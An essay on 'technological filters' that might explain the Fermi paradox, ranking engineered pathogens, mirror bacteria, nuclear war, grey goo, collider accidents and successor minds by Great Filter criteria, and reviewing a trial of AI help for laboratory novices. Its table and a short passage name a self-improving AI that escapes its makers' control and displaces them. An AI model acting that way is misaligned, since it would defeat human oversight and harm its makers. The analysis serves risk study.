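# Technological filters: which inventions could end civilisations, and how the candidates can be ranked

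## The silent sky and what a technological filter must do

A technological filter is an invention that ends nearly every civilisation that makes it. The idea comes from attempts to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If most species that reach an industrial stage later invent something fatal, the Galaxy could produce many such species and still look empty. The idea also bears on humanity's future, since we may not have made the fatal invention yet.

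In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave that name to whatever makes it extremely rare for lifeless matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. An early filter acts before a species reaches humanity's present stage (the origin of life might be extremely unlikely, for example), and a late filter acts afterwards. Technological filters are late filters, and the candidates fall into two groups. Destroyers, such as an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war, would end a civilisation and leave no mind behind. Successors are engineered minds, artificial or biological, that would outlive or displace their makers.

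People can easily confuse the question of which inventions could explain the silent sky with the question of which is most likely to end human civilisation. The two questions need different evidence, and an invention that ranks high on one can rank near the bottom on the other.

### Fermi's question and the speed of travel

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Where Are They?* (2008) states the usual form of the puzzle. The Galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars, many of them have planets, and many of those systems are much older than ours. Yet no visitor has arrived, and no radio telescope has picked up a signal from another civilisation.

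The stars are far apart, but there has been enough time for a civilisation to cross the Galaxy, which is more than ten billion years old and only about 100,000 light years across. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, unmanned spacecraft that land on a planet or asteroid, mine it, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. He estimates that such probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, including stops, if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light. At a hundredth, they might need twenty million years.

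*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) gives the speed of an advancing front of settlement as d / (d/v + T), where suitable systems are plentiful and evenly spaced. Here d is the length of one hop, v is the speed of the ship, and T is the time a new settlement needs before it launches a ship of its own. With hops of ten light years, ships at one per cent of light speed and pauses of a century, the front gains ten light years every 1,100 years and crosses the Galaxy in about 11 million years. With pauses of 10,000 years, the crossing still takes only about 110 million years, around one per cent of the Galaxy's age. The number of ships is no great obstacle either, because a single probe whose descendants double in number at each round has more than 100 billion of them after 37 rounds.

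In some simulations, exploration takes much longer. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* concludes that the process is "horribly slow" and offers this as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites a simulation in which eight probes with eight subprobes each needed 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of the Galaxy. With 200 probes, the time fell to about 15 million years. Exploration is slow mostly because there are so few probes, and probes that copy themselves remove that limit.

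William Newman and Carl Sagan had a better argument for slowness, based on motive. They reasoned in 1981 that a long-lived civilisation must have low population growth and that a civilisation with low growth will not settle its neighbours, so the Galaxy might take longer than its own age to fill. Most models, however, give times far below the Galaxy's age, according to *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013). The argument also requires every civilisation to remain uninterested in expansion. Bostrom points out that a civilisation content to stay at home might change its mind after fifty thousand years, a negligible delay on this scale, and that one expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the Galaxy whatever the others did.

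None of this proves that the Galaxy is empty. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also modelled settlements that die out, and found steady states in which a settled Galaxy still contains empty regions, so Earth could be in one of them and remain unvisited. Other critics object that the search for signals has barely begun. In the review *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) reply that the last step of Hanson's scheme is an explosion of colonisation, which astronomers would readily have detected by now. This reply works for an expansion that remakes everything it reaches, but is weaker for thin and patchy settlement. The main thing to explain is therefore the absence of a conspicuous and lasting expansion.

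### Hanson's chain

Hanson set out the path from dead matter to such an expansion in nine steps, and did not claim that the list was complete:

1. the right star system, organic chemicals included
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
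9. an explosion of colonisation

Biologists have plausible accounts of why each early step might be fairly likely, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how humanity could reach the last step within a million years. Together, these accounts imply that the sky should be full of visible engineering. We see none, so at least one of the accounts is wrong.

If life often reaches humanity's present stage, the silent sky implies that it rarely goes on to expand visibly. Let P be the chance that a star system gets as far as humanity has, and Q the chance that a civilisation at this stage later expands visibly. The observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars and no expansion in sight, so P × Q cannot be much above 10<sup>-22</sup>. If life and intelligence come easily, with P at one in a thousand, then Q cannot be much above 10<sup>-19</sup>, and humanity's chance of spreading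 is effectively nil. Raising the estimate of P by any factor lowers the limit on Q by the same factor. Bostrom hopes that Mars turns out to be sterile because a second, independent origin of life so close to Earth would raise the estimate of P and so lower that of Q.

The early steps could account for nearly all of the filter. Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps (not quite the ones listed above), and added one step for the right planet and star and one for a civilisation's failure to destroy itself. If each of these eleven had odds of one in a hundred, the product would be 10<sup>-22</sup>, which is about low enough to explain the silent sky. But even if only a small part of the filter remained, humanity's chances would be poor. In a later post, *Beware Future Filters* (2010), Hanson worked with a filter of 10<sup>20</sup> and supposed that a tenth of it, counted in powers of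 ten, still lay ahead. That tenth is a factor of 100, which leaves less than a one per cent chance of getting through.

The dates of the great biological innovations on Earth are a poor guide to where the filter lies. Hanson shows why with a puzzle about locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The hour nearly always runs out first, but in the rare cases where all five locks open in time, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average. Success within a deadline makes all the hard steps look equally quick, however hard they were. Observers on a planet where life succeeded are looking back at one of the lucky runs, so they can infer little about the odds from the pace of events there.

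The evidence is therefore consistent with the whole filter lying in the past. Hanson thought that most of it probably lay in the evolution of life and intelligence. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord go further. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarises their argument that the biological factors are so uncertain that humanity may quite plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe, in which case there is no paradox. A technological filter is one candidate explanation for the silent sky, and it competes with a very rare origin of life.

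### Four tests

Bostrom sets two conditions for a technology to act as a filter. Virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations must eventually discover it, and the discovery must lead almost universally to existential disaster, meaning an event that wipes out the species or permanently ruins its prospects. These are the tests of universality and completeness. Two more tests follow from the facts that need explaining. The disaster must happen before the invention's makers spread to other stars (timing), and the invention must leave nothing behind that astronomers should have seen (silence).

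A filter must be universal, which rules out asteroids. According to Wilman and colleagues, objects about ten kilometres across hit the Earth roughly every 100 million years. Hanson allows a species like ours a million years to begin its expansion, so the chance of such an impact in that time is about one in a hundred. Even if every impact were fatal, about 99 civilisations out of 100 would escape. The same reasoning rules out supervolcanoes and any other danger that depends on bad luck, because some civilisations will be lucky and a few are enough to fill the sky. An invention could stop every civilisation, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and a civilisation reaches the dangerous discovery through its own progress.

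Completeness is hard to satisfy because life may recover from a disaster, given enough time. Rome and the cities of the Maya fell, but Bostrom notes that a delay of a few thousand years can't explain the silent sky. A species could collapse a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that even human extinction could be only a delay. Earth may support life for another 1.5 billion years. If a disaster killed every human and most other animals, the survivors would probably still have complex cells and sex, and evolution would have time to produce something like humans again. This argument depends on the judgement that evolution has passed no hard step in the last half billion years. If big brains or language were a fluke, killing the one species that has them would be enough to satisfy completeness.

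Hanson observes that a devastating war would probably have to come before dispersal across the solar system, unless it could destroy the Sun, because a colony out of range can carry on. The fatal invention therefore has to arrive before self-sufficient settlements in space do, and this has to happen in nearly every civilisation.

The silent sky is hardest to reconcile with filters that leave a successor. A powerful artificial intelligence that destroyed its makers and then rebuilt the Galaxy would be as conspicuous as any other expansion. Hanson credits this point to Katja Grace and also applies it to "grey goo", tiny machines that turn everything they touch into copies of themselves. Goo that spread rapidly from star to star would be visible, so only a slow kind could belong to a future filter. In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) suggests from the same silence that machines will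 never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. That inference seems too quick, because a probe needs no consciousness to copy itself, and the sky could be empty simply because nobody ever built one.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) describes the Great Filter and unfriendly artificial intelligence as anti-correlated risks, and he assumes in his models that humanity is in danger from at most one of them.

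### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later considered the same kind of technology as a public policy problem. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

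Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

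Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes too easy. His example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but a large population would still include hundreds who did. In Type 2a, powerful actors have a reason to cause mass destruction. If the superpowers had been able to track each other's missile submarines, neither could have counted on striking back after an attack, and each would have had a strong motive to strike first. In Type 2b, many actors each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, as with greenhouse gas emissions on a planet whose climate was several times more sensitive than Earth's. In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes a disaster by accident. The standard example is a physics experiment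 that starts to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet.

A black ball in this sense need not be a technological filter. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. That threshold is sensible for policy, but a civilisation could recover from either within a few centuries, so neither would explain the silent sky. His hypothesis also allows that a civilisation with good enough policing or global government may survive, whereas a filter must stop nearly every civilisation. Other species may differ from us in temperament and politics, and if a modest share of them live under a single stable government before they invent the dangerous technology, that share will survive. Type 0 is the exception, because the danger is hidden and even perfectly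 coordinated actors would go ahead. If physics does contain such a danger, it would destroy well-governed civilisations too.

### Counting the strength of a filter

The strength of a filter is F = −log<sub>10</sub>(s), where s is the share of civilisations that survive it. An invention that kills 90 per cent of civilisations has a strength of 1, or one order of magnitude, while one that kills 10 per cent has a strength of 0.046. The asteroids above have a strength of about 0.004, even assuming every hit is fatal.

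Logarithms are convenient because the strengths of independent dangers can be added. Ten independent dangers that each kill half of the civilisations that meet them have a combined strength of about 3. It would take 73 such dangers to reach the full 22 orders of magnitude that the observable universe seems to require. Hanson considers a far more severe case, in which only one world in a million at our stage escapes war or ecological ruin. That is a strength of 6, which, as he says, still leaves most of the filter unexplained.

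A late filter need not supply all 22, because it acts only on the civilisations that get through the early steps. If a million civilisations have ever reached our stage, a filter with a strength of 6 would leave about one of them, and a much weaker filter would leave many.

The formula also shows that even a few exceptions greatly weaken a filter. Suppose a share u of civilisations makes the invention, and it kills a share k of those. The share that survives is then 1 − uk. If one civilisation in a hundred never makes the invention, the strength cannot exceed 2, however deadly the invention is. If 999 in 1,000 make it and it kills 999 in 1,000 of those, the strength is about 2.7. For a filter to be strong, both shares must be extremely close to one, which is all that "virtually all" and "almost universally" mean in Bostrom's conditions.

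So a risk can be grave for humanity and explain almost none of the sky's silence. Wilman and colleagues quote Ord's estimate of a one in six chance that humanity comes to an end within the next century. If every civilisation faced those odds for one century, the filter's strength would be 0.08. If the odds stayed the same in every later century, the total would grow by one order of magnitude about every thirteen centuries, so how long the risk lasts matters a good deal. Conversely, an invention that kills 99 civilisations in 100 and one that kills 999,999 in a million offer much the same prospect to the people concerned, but differ by a factor of 10,000 as explanations of the silence.

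### The candidates

Published lists of possible filters tend to mix the two questions. *Avoiding the "Great Filter"* (Jiang, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) names nuclear war, pathogens, artificial intelligence, impacts from space and climate change. Impacts fail on universality. Climate change probably does too, since its severity depends on how much fossil fuel a planet has and how sensitive its atmosphere is, which will vary between worlds. Hanson adds a world government that forbids expansion for as long as life survives, and worries about it roughly as much as about war. Such a government could in principle be a filter, but it is a form of rule that neither kills its subjects nor replaces them with an engineered mind. That leaves six inventions, each given with the test that looks hardest for it to pass.

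| Group | Candidate | How it would end its makers | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Engineered pathogens | A small group releases a disease that kills everyone (Type 1) | Completeness: no isolated population may survive |
| Destroyer | Nuclear weapons | Rival states fight an all-out war (Type 2a) | Completeness: survivors may rebuild |
| Destroyer | Replicating machines | Self-copying devices consume the living world | Silence: the machines must not spread visibly between stars |
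| Destroyer | Physics accidents | An experiment destroys the planet (Type 0) | Universality: known physics gives such an accident a negligible chance |
| Successor | Self-improving artificial intelligence | A system outgrows its makers' control and displaces them | Silence: the system may itself expand |
| Successor | Genetically engineered successors | Altered descendants displace the original species | Silence: the descendants may expand in its place |

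## Assessments of pathogens, nuclear weapons, replicating machines and physics experiments

Researchers have studied all four threats, usually to assess the danger to people and seldom to explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. Their estimates mostly cover only the number of deaths, but a filter must also leave no one able to rebuild civilisation.

### Pathogens and mirror bacteria

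To end a civilisation, a disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Natural diseases have rarely come close. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. The paper's worst human case is the Americas after European contact, where epidemics may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. The same death rate worldwide today would leave about 800 million survivors.

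An engineered disease could be worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios in which civilisation collapses, probably after someone releases a modified pathogen. In one, the outbreak disrupts food, water, power and policing. In the other, the disease spreads to most of humanity before it causes symptoms. But a contagious disease could cause collapse much more easily than extinction, because it stops spreading when survivors are few and far apart or turn strangers away. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, whom the review cites, call the likelihood of extinction from an engineered agent "extremely low", though they do not rule it out.

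Mirror bacteria might escape this limit, because they would not depend on people to spread. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, since it would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but a laboratory might one day build one.

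*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, sets out the danger of mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors include researchers who had hoped to create such bacteria, and most of the group were at first sceptical of the danger. The argument starts with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by molecular shape. Mirror-image molecules fit the body's receptors and enzymes poorly. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally lets the immune system display fragments of an invader, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies.

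Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would enter the same way but might then multiply unchecked. They would need no special adaptation to their host, so the same strain might infect humans, other animals and plants.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria would face few natural controls. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that other microbes make might not work on them. Mirror bacteria could therefore persist in the environment and infect people repeatedly. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

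An island community can keep out influenza by turning away ships, but would find it much harder to keep out a bacterium that wild animals carry and that also kills crops. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some places, though Adamala and colleagues think these measures are very unlikely to stop the bacterium from spreading through the world's ecosystems. People in sealed shelters who could grow their own food there would have the best chance of surviving.

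This does not show that nobody would survive. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes a warning from the technical report that accompanied the *Science* article that mirror bacteria could drive "vulnerable" plant and animal species to extinction. This is a weaker claim than one of human extinction. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody has made a mirror cell and what is known about immune responses comes from single mirror molecules. A mirror bacterium would be worse than its ordinary relatives at using many nutrients, and the ecological scenario depends on how much this would slow it down. Adamala and colleagues think that many environments and potential hosts contain enough usable food.

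The *Science* article recommends that nobody create mirror organisms, that research with this goal not be permitted and that funders refuse to pay for it, while work on individual mirror molecules for medicine should continue. Organisers announced follow-up meetings, including at universities in Manchester and Singapore, to test the findings and discuss prevention. The article puts the ability to make mirror organisms at least a decade away, and two of its authors, writing for Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years. In it, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, another of the article's authors, attributes the wide range to uncertainty about how many of the steps will be hard.

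Mirror life is a stronger candidate for a filter because the danger might exist on most inhabited planets, since any biochemistry that uses molecules of one handedness has a possible mirror version. This is a guess, because all known life shares a single origin. But civilisations have little reason to create mirror life. Adamala and colleagues find the benefits limited, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways, and expect that creating it would need large investments and major technical advances. The danger can also be foreseen, since human biologists noticed it at least ten years before mirror life could be made. If even one civilisation in ten sees the problem and holds back, the strength of the filter cannot exceed 1, however deadly the bacteria are.

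Holding back would become much harder if the work became cheap and easy, because far more people would have to comply with a ban. The same is true of ordinary engineered pathogens, which is one reason people want to know whether AI systems can teach laboratory skills to beginners.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (AI systems that write and answer questions in ordinary language) help novices with laboratory work in biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight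 weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The gap was largest in growing cells, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped.

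These figures are compatible with AI giving no help or a good deal of help. Only nine people completed the core sequence, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from a fall in the success rate of about three quarters to a rise of 2.6 times.

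After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fair evidence against a tenfold gain for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it does little to rule out a 50% gain or even a doubling.

Several features of the experiment could have made AI look less useful than it can be. Participants received only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn from a video than from text. But the tasks were easier than a real attempt, because participants worked in an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and never had to join the separate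 tasks into one project.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models they tested are more than a year old, and the trial covered only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. It also bears only on how many people could attempt an attack. Better AI help could increase that number, but it would not by itself make a pathogen capable of killing everyone.

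### Nuclear war

The explosions of a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Most people live far from any likely target, but nuclear winter, which scientists first modelled in the early 1980s, would threaten them too. Bombs set cities on fire, which produces soot. If the heat carries the soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, it stays there for years, spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The surface then cools and crops fail.

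ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, and a war between Russia and the United States over five billion. The estimates come from combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In the mildest case, 100 small weapons put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the world's main crops yield about 7 per cent fewer calories over the next few years. In the most severe case, 4,400 weapons put up 150 million tonnes of soot, and the calorie yield falls by about 90 per cent three to four years after the war.

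The death tolls depend heavily on how people respond. The figure of five billion applies if all international food trade stops and farmers keep feeding half of the usual grain to livestock. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the worst of the India-Pakistan cases, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain that now goes to animals, wasted nothing and shared food worldwide, but that is unlikely after a nuclear war. The calculation also leaves out the destruction of ports, power stations and supply chains, so the death toll could be higher.

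#### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of similar wars. Michael Mills and colleagues, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities, predicted a global nuclear winter, while Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, did not.

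In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner's group simulated a war in which each side explodes fifty 15-kiloton bombs. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, as earlier researchers had done, they found similar cooling. When they simulated the fires instead, the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow soon remove it. The effect on temperature was small and lasted at most five years. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether city fires would send soot high into the atmosphere.

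The answer may depend on moisture. When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat that carries the smoke higher, and critics object that the Los Alamos simulation left this out. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) notes that most current models of rising plumes cannot represent moisture and clouds properly. It also lists basic facts about burning cities that nobody knows well, such as how much fuel a modern city contains and how rubble burns. If the critics are right, the reassuring result for a small war is much less convincing. Either way, a simulation of 100 small bombs provides little evidence about a war with thousands of larger ones.

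In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes little sense if the resulting winter would starve the country that launched it. This possible bias is a reason to want independent checks, but it cannot show which simulation of a fire is correct. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

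The National Academies did no modelling and did not choose between the two camps, but they concluded that many earlier studies assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals allow. Their largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, and they assume that countries would use about half their stockpiles. They are most uncertain about the fires and about how societies would react, which are the two ends of the chain. Congress had excluded radioactive fallout from the study, so the report leaves open how many deaths it would add.

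#### Who would survive

Even the worst estimate of famine after a nuclear war leaves roughly a billion people alive, about as many as were alive in 1800. The estimate covers countries with a total population of 6.7 billion. In the case with the most soot, 360 million people die in the attacks and about 5.3 billion are without food by the end of the second year. Australia fares best in the calculation because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

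Other studies look at how survivors could feed themselves. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could do so with frost-resistant crops if all its trade ended. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets for the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, using foods that people could still produce with less sunlight. It is doubtful that a shattered society could organise any of this, but only a few communities would need to manage it for civilisation to get through the filter.

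Nuclear war scores poorly on completeness. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is unlikely to cause extinction directly, although it would leave survivors less able to deal with other dangers. A billion survivors with libraries and scrap metal would not need to repeat all of human history, so the war would probably only delay them.

The case for nuclear weapons as a universal danger is mixed. Any civilisation that learns enough physics will discover nuclear energy, but the danger depends on how many weapons rival states build and where they aim them. Humans had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and now have about 12,500. Another species might build a much larger arsenal, or fight again each time it recovered, but nuclear war would be a filter only if nearly all species did so.

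### Replicating machines

The engineer Robert Freitas calls the spread of grey goo "global ecophagy", the consumption of the living world. Earth's living things have a dry mass of about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. In theory, a single replicator weighing 10<sup>-15</sup> kilograms would need only about 100 doublings to match it, which would take just over four days at one doubling per hour. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists factors that would slow such machines down: the speed at which they can spread, their need for energy and particular chemical elements, the resistance of living ecosystems, the waste heat they produce and people's readiness to stop them.

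Airborne replicators could spread no faster than the wind carried them, however fast they multiplied. The farthest point on Earth from any release site is about 20,000 kilometres away, so replicators drifting on a steady wind of ten metres per second would take about 23 days to reach it. People could shorten this by releasing them in many places at once.

Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that a replicator must use about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of material it transforms. Consuming 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms would therefore release about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Released within a week, that is more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun in the same time. Over 20 months, the extra heat would average about 3.7 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Freitas similarly estimates that machines working slowly enough to add only about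 4°C to global warming would take about 20 months. Faster replicators would release heat at a higher rate and so be easier to detect.

These limits would give people a warning, but twenty months is very little time to invent a defence from nothing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, concludes that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take a lot of work to develop and deploy. They also argue against banning research on molecular nanotechnology, since a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups that might develop defences. A civilisation would therefore need to prepare before the machines existed, and some presumably wouldn't.

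It is unclear whether anyone could build the most alarming replicators. Freitas described an "aerovore", an airborne machine that would copy itself using atmospheric gases. Finney (2000), in a reply on a mailing list, noted that such a machine would have to consist entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Most of the larger designs of the time needed metals or other heavier elements. He added that an aerovore, if possible, could multiply reasonably fast.

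Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler made a broader objection in 2004, arguing that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Drexler's early writing had done much to spread the fear of grey goo because it imagined people using swarms of these replicators to make goods. In the 2004 argument, a factory full of molecular machinery could make many products, including the parts of another factory, while fixed in place and dependent on people for power and purified chemicals. Its parts could do nothing outside the factory. Anyone trying to make grey goo would have to solve further hard problems, such as how the machine would find raw materials and protect itself outdoors, and would gain nothing useful by doing so.

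This argument rules out grey goo as an industrial accident, at least for a civilisation that builds its factories sensibly, but not as a weapon or an act of malice. For deliberate use to be a universal filter, however, nearly every civilisation would need to contain people with the skill and desire to make such a machine, and they would have to succeed before anyone built a defence.

If grey goo did work, its destruction would be more complete than that of a plague or a war. Hanson's argument that intelligent life might evolve again after human extinction relies on the survival of complex animals and plants, and machines that consumed all living things would eliminate these. People in sealed shelters might survive for a while, but they would come out to a planet with no food. It is hard to explain, however, why anyone would have built the machines. Mirror bacteria are arguably a more realistic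 form of grey goo, since ordinary bacteria already feed and copy themselves in the wild.

### Physics experiments

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or their components together at very high energies, and people have imagined three ways this could destroy the Earth. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, or a strangelet, a particle of strange matter that turns the ordinary matter it touches into more strange matter. It might also trigger vacuum decay. In some theories, empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough event could produce a small bubble of the lower state. The bubble would expand at almost the speed of light, and nothing made of atoms could survive inside it. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the astronomer Martin Rees has written that the risk from present experiments is zero under the most favoured theories,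 but that other theories allow such disasters.

The main argument that collider experiments are safe is that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years, and the Earth has survived. When a fast particle hits a proton at rest, the energy available for making new particles is about √(2*Emc*²), where *E* is the energy of the fast particle and *mc*² is the energy of the proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was designed to collide protons at 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray needs about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match that, and astronomers have recorded rays more than a thousand times as energetic.

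One weakness of the cosmic-ray safety argument is that the products of a cosmic-ray collision fly onwards so fast that a dangerous particle might pass straight through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so some of the particles they create could move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists answer that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast products, and that such stars have lasted for billions of years. The objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble would grow however fast its starting point was moving.

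#### The evidence of survivors

The cosmic-ray argument has a subtler problem, which is that any observers would find that their own planet had survived even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, therefore say that many earlier limits on the risk gave "a false sense of security". They instead used the date at which the Earth formed as evidence, because survival would not bias it.

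If catastrophes occur at a constant rate λ, and each ruins a region of space whether or not its planets have formed yet, then a planet that forms at time *t* and needs a further time *d* to produce observers will do so with probability e<sup>-λ(*t*+*d*)</sup>. If λ is large, nearly all observers will live on planets that formed early, because regions rarely survive long enough for later planets to produce them. With one catastrophe every 100 million years on average, a planet that formed a billion years before the Earth would be about 22,000 times as likely to produce observers. Yet the Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From the ages of planets, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

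*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the derivation contains a fundamental error, because most of the disasters in question would threaten a place only once it had a planet. Hostile robots spreading through space, which Tegmark and Bostrom also considered, would presumably go to planets that had already formed. In the formula's terms, a planet exposed only after it forms survives with probability e<sup>-λ*d*</sup>, which is the same for early and late planets, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about λ. The objection seems right for black holes and strangelets that destroy single planets. It is much weaker for vacuum decay, since a bubble would also stop planets from forming later in the space it had filled.

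Tegmark and Bostrom also argued that the chance of an accelerator destroying the Earth is at most 10<sup>-12</sup> per year, which they called reassuringly small. If the reply is correct, that limit needs other support.

#### When the calculation may be wrong

Published estimates of this kind of risk vary a good deal. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report estimates for the American Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider that range from 10<sup>-5</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup>. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although one, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>.

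Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument could contain a mistake in the theory, in the model or in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

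P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose that P(*X* | *A*) is 10<sup>-40</sup>, that one such argument in a thousand is unsound, and that the chance of disaster would be one in a million if this argument were unsound. The first term is then negligible and the second is 10<sup>-9</sup>, so almost all of the total probability of disaster comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

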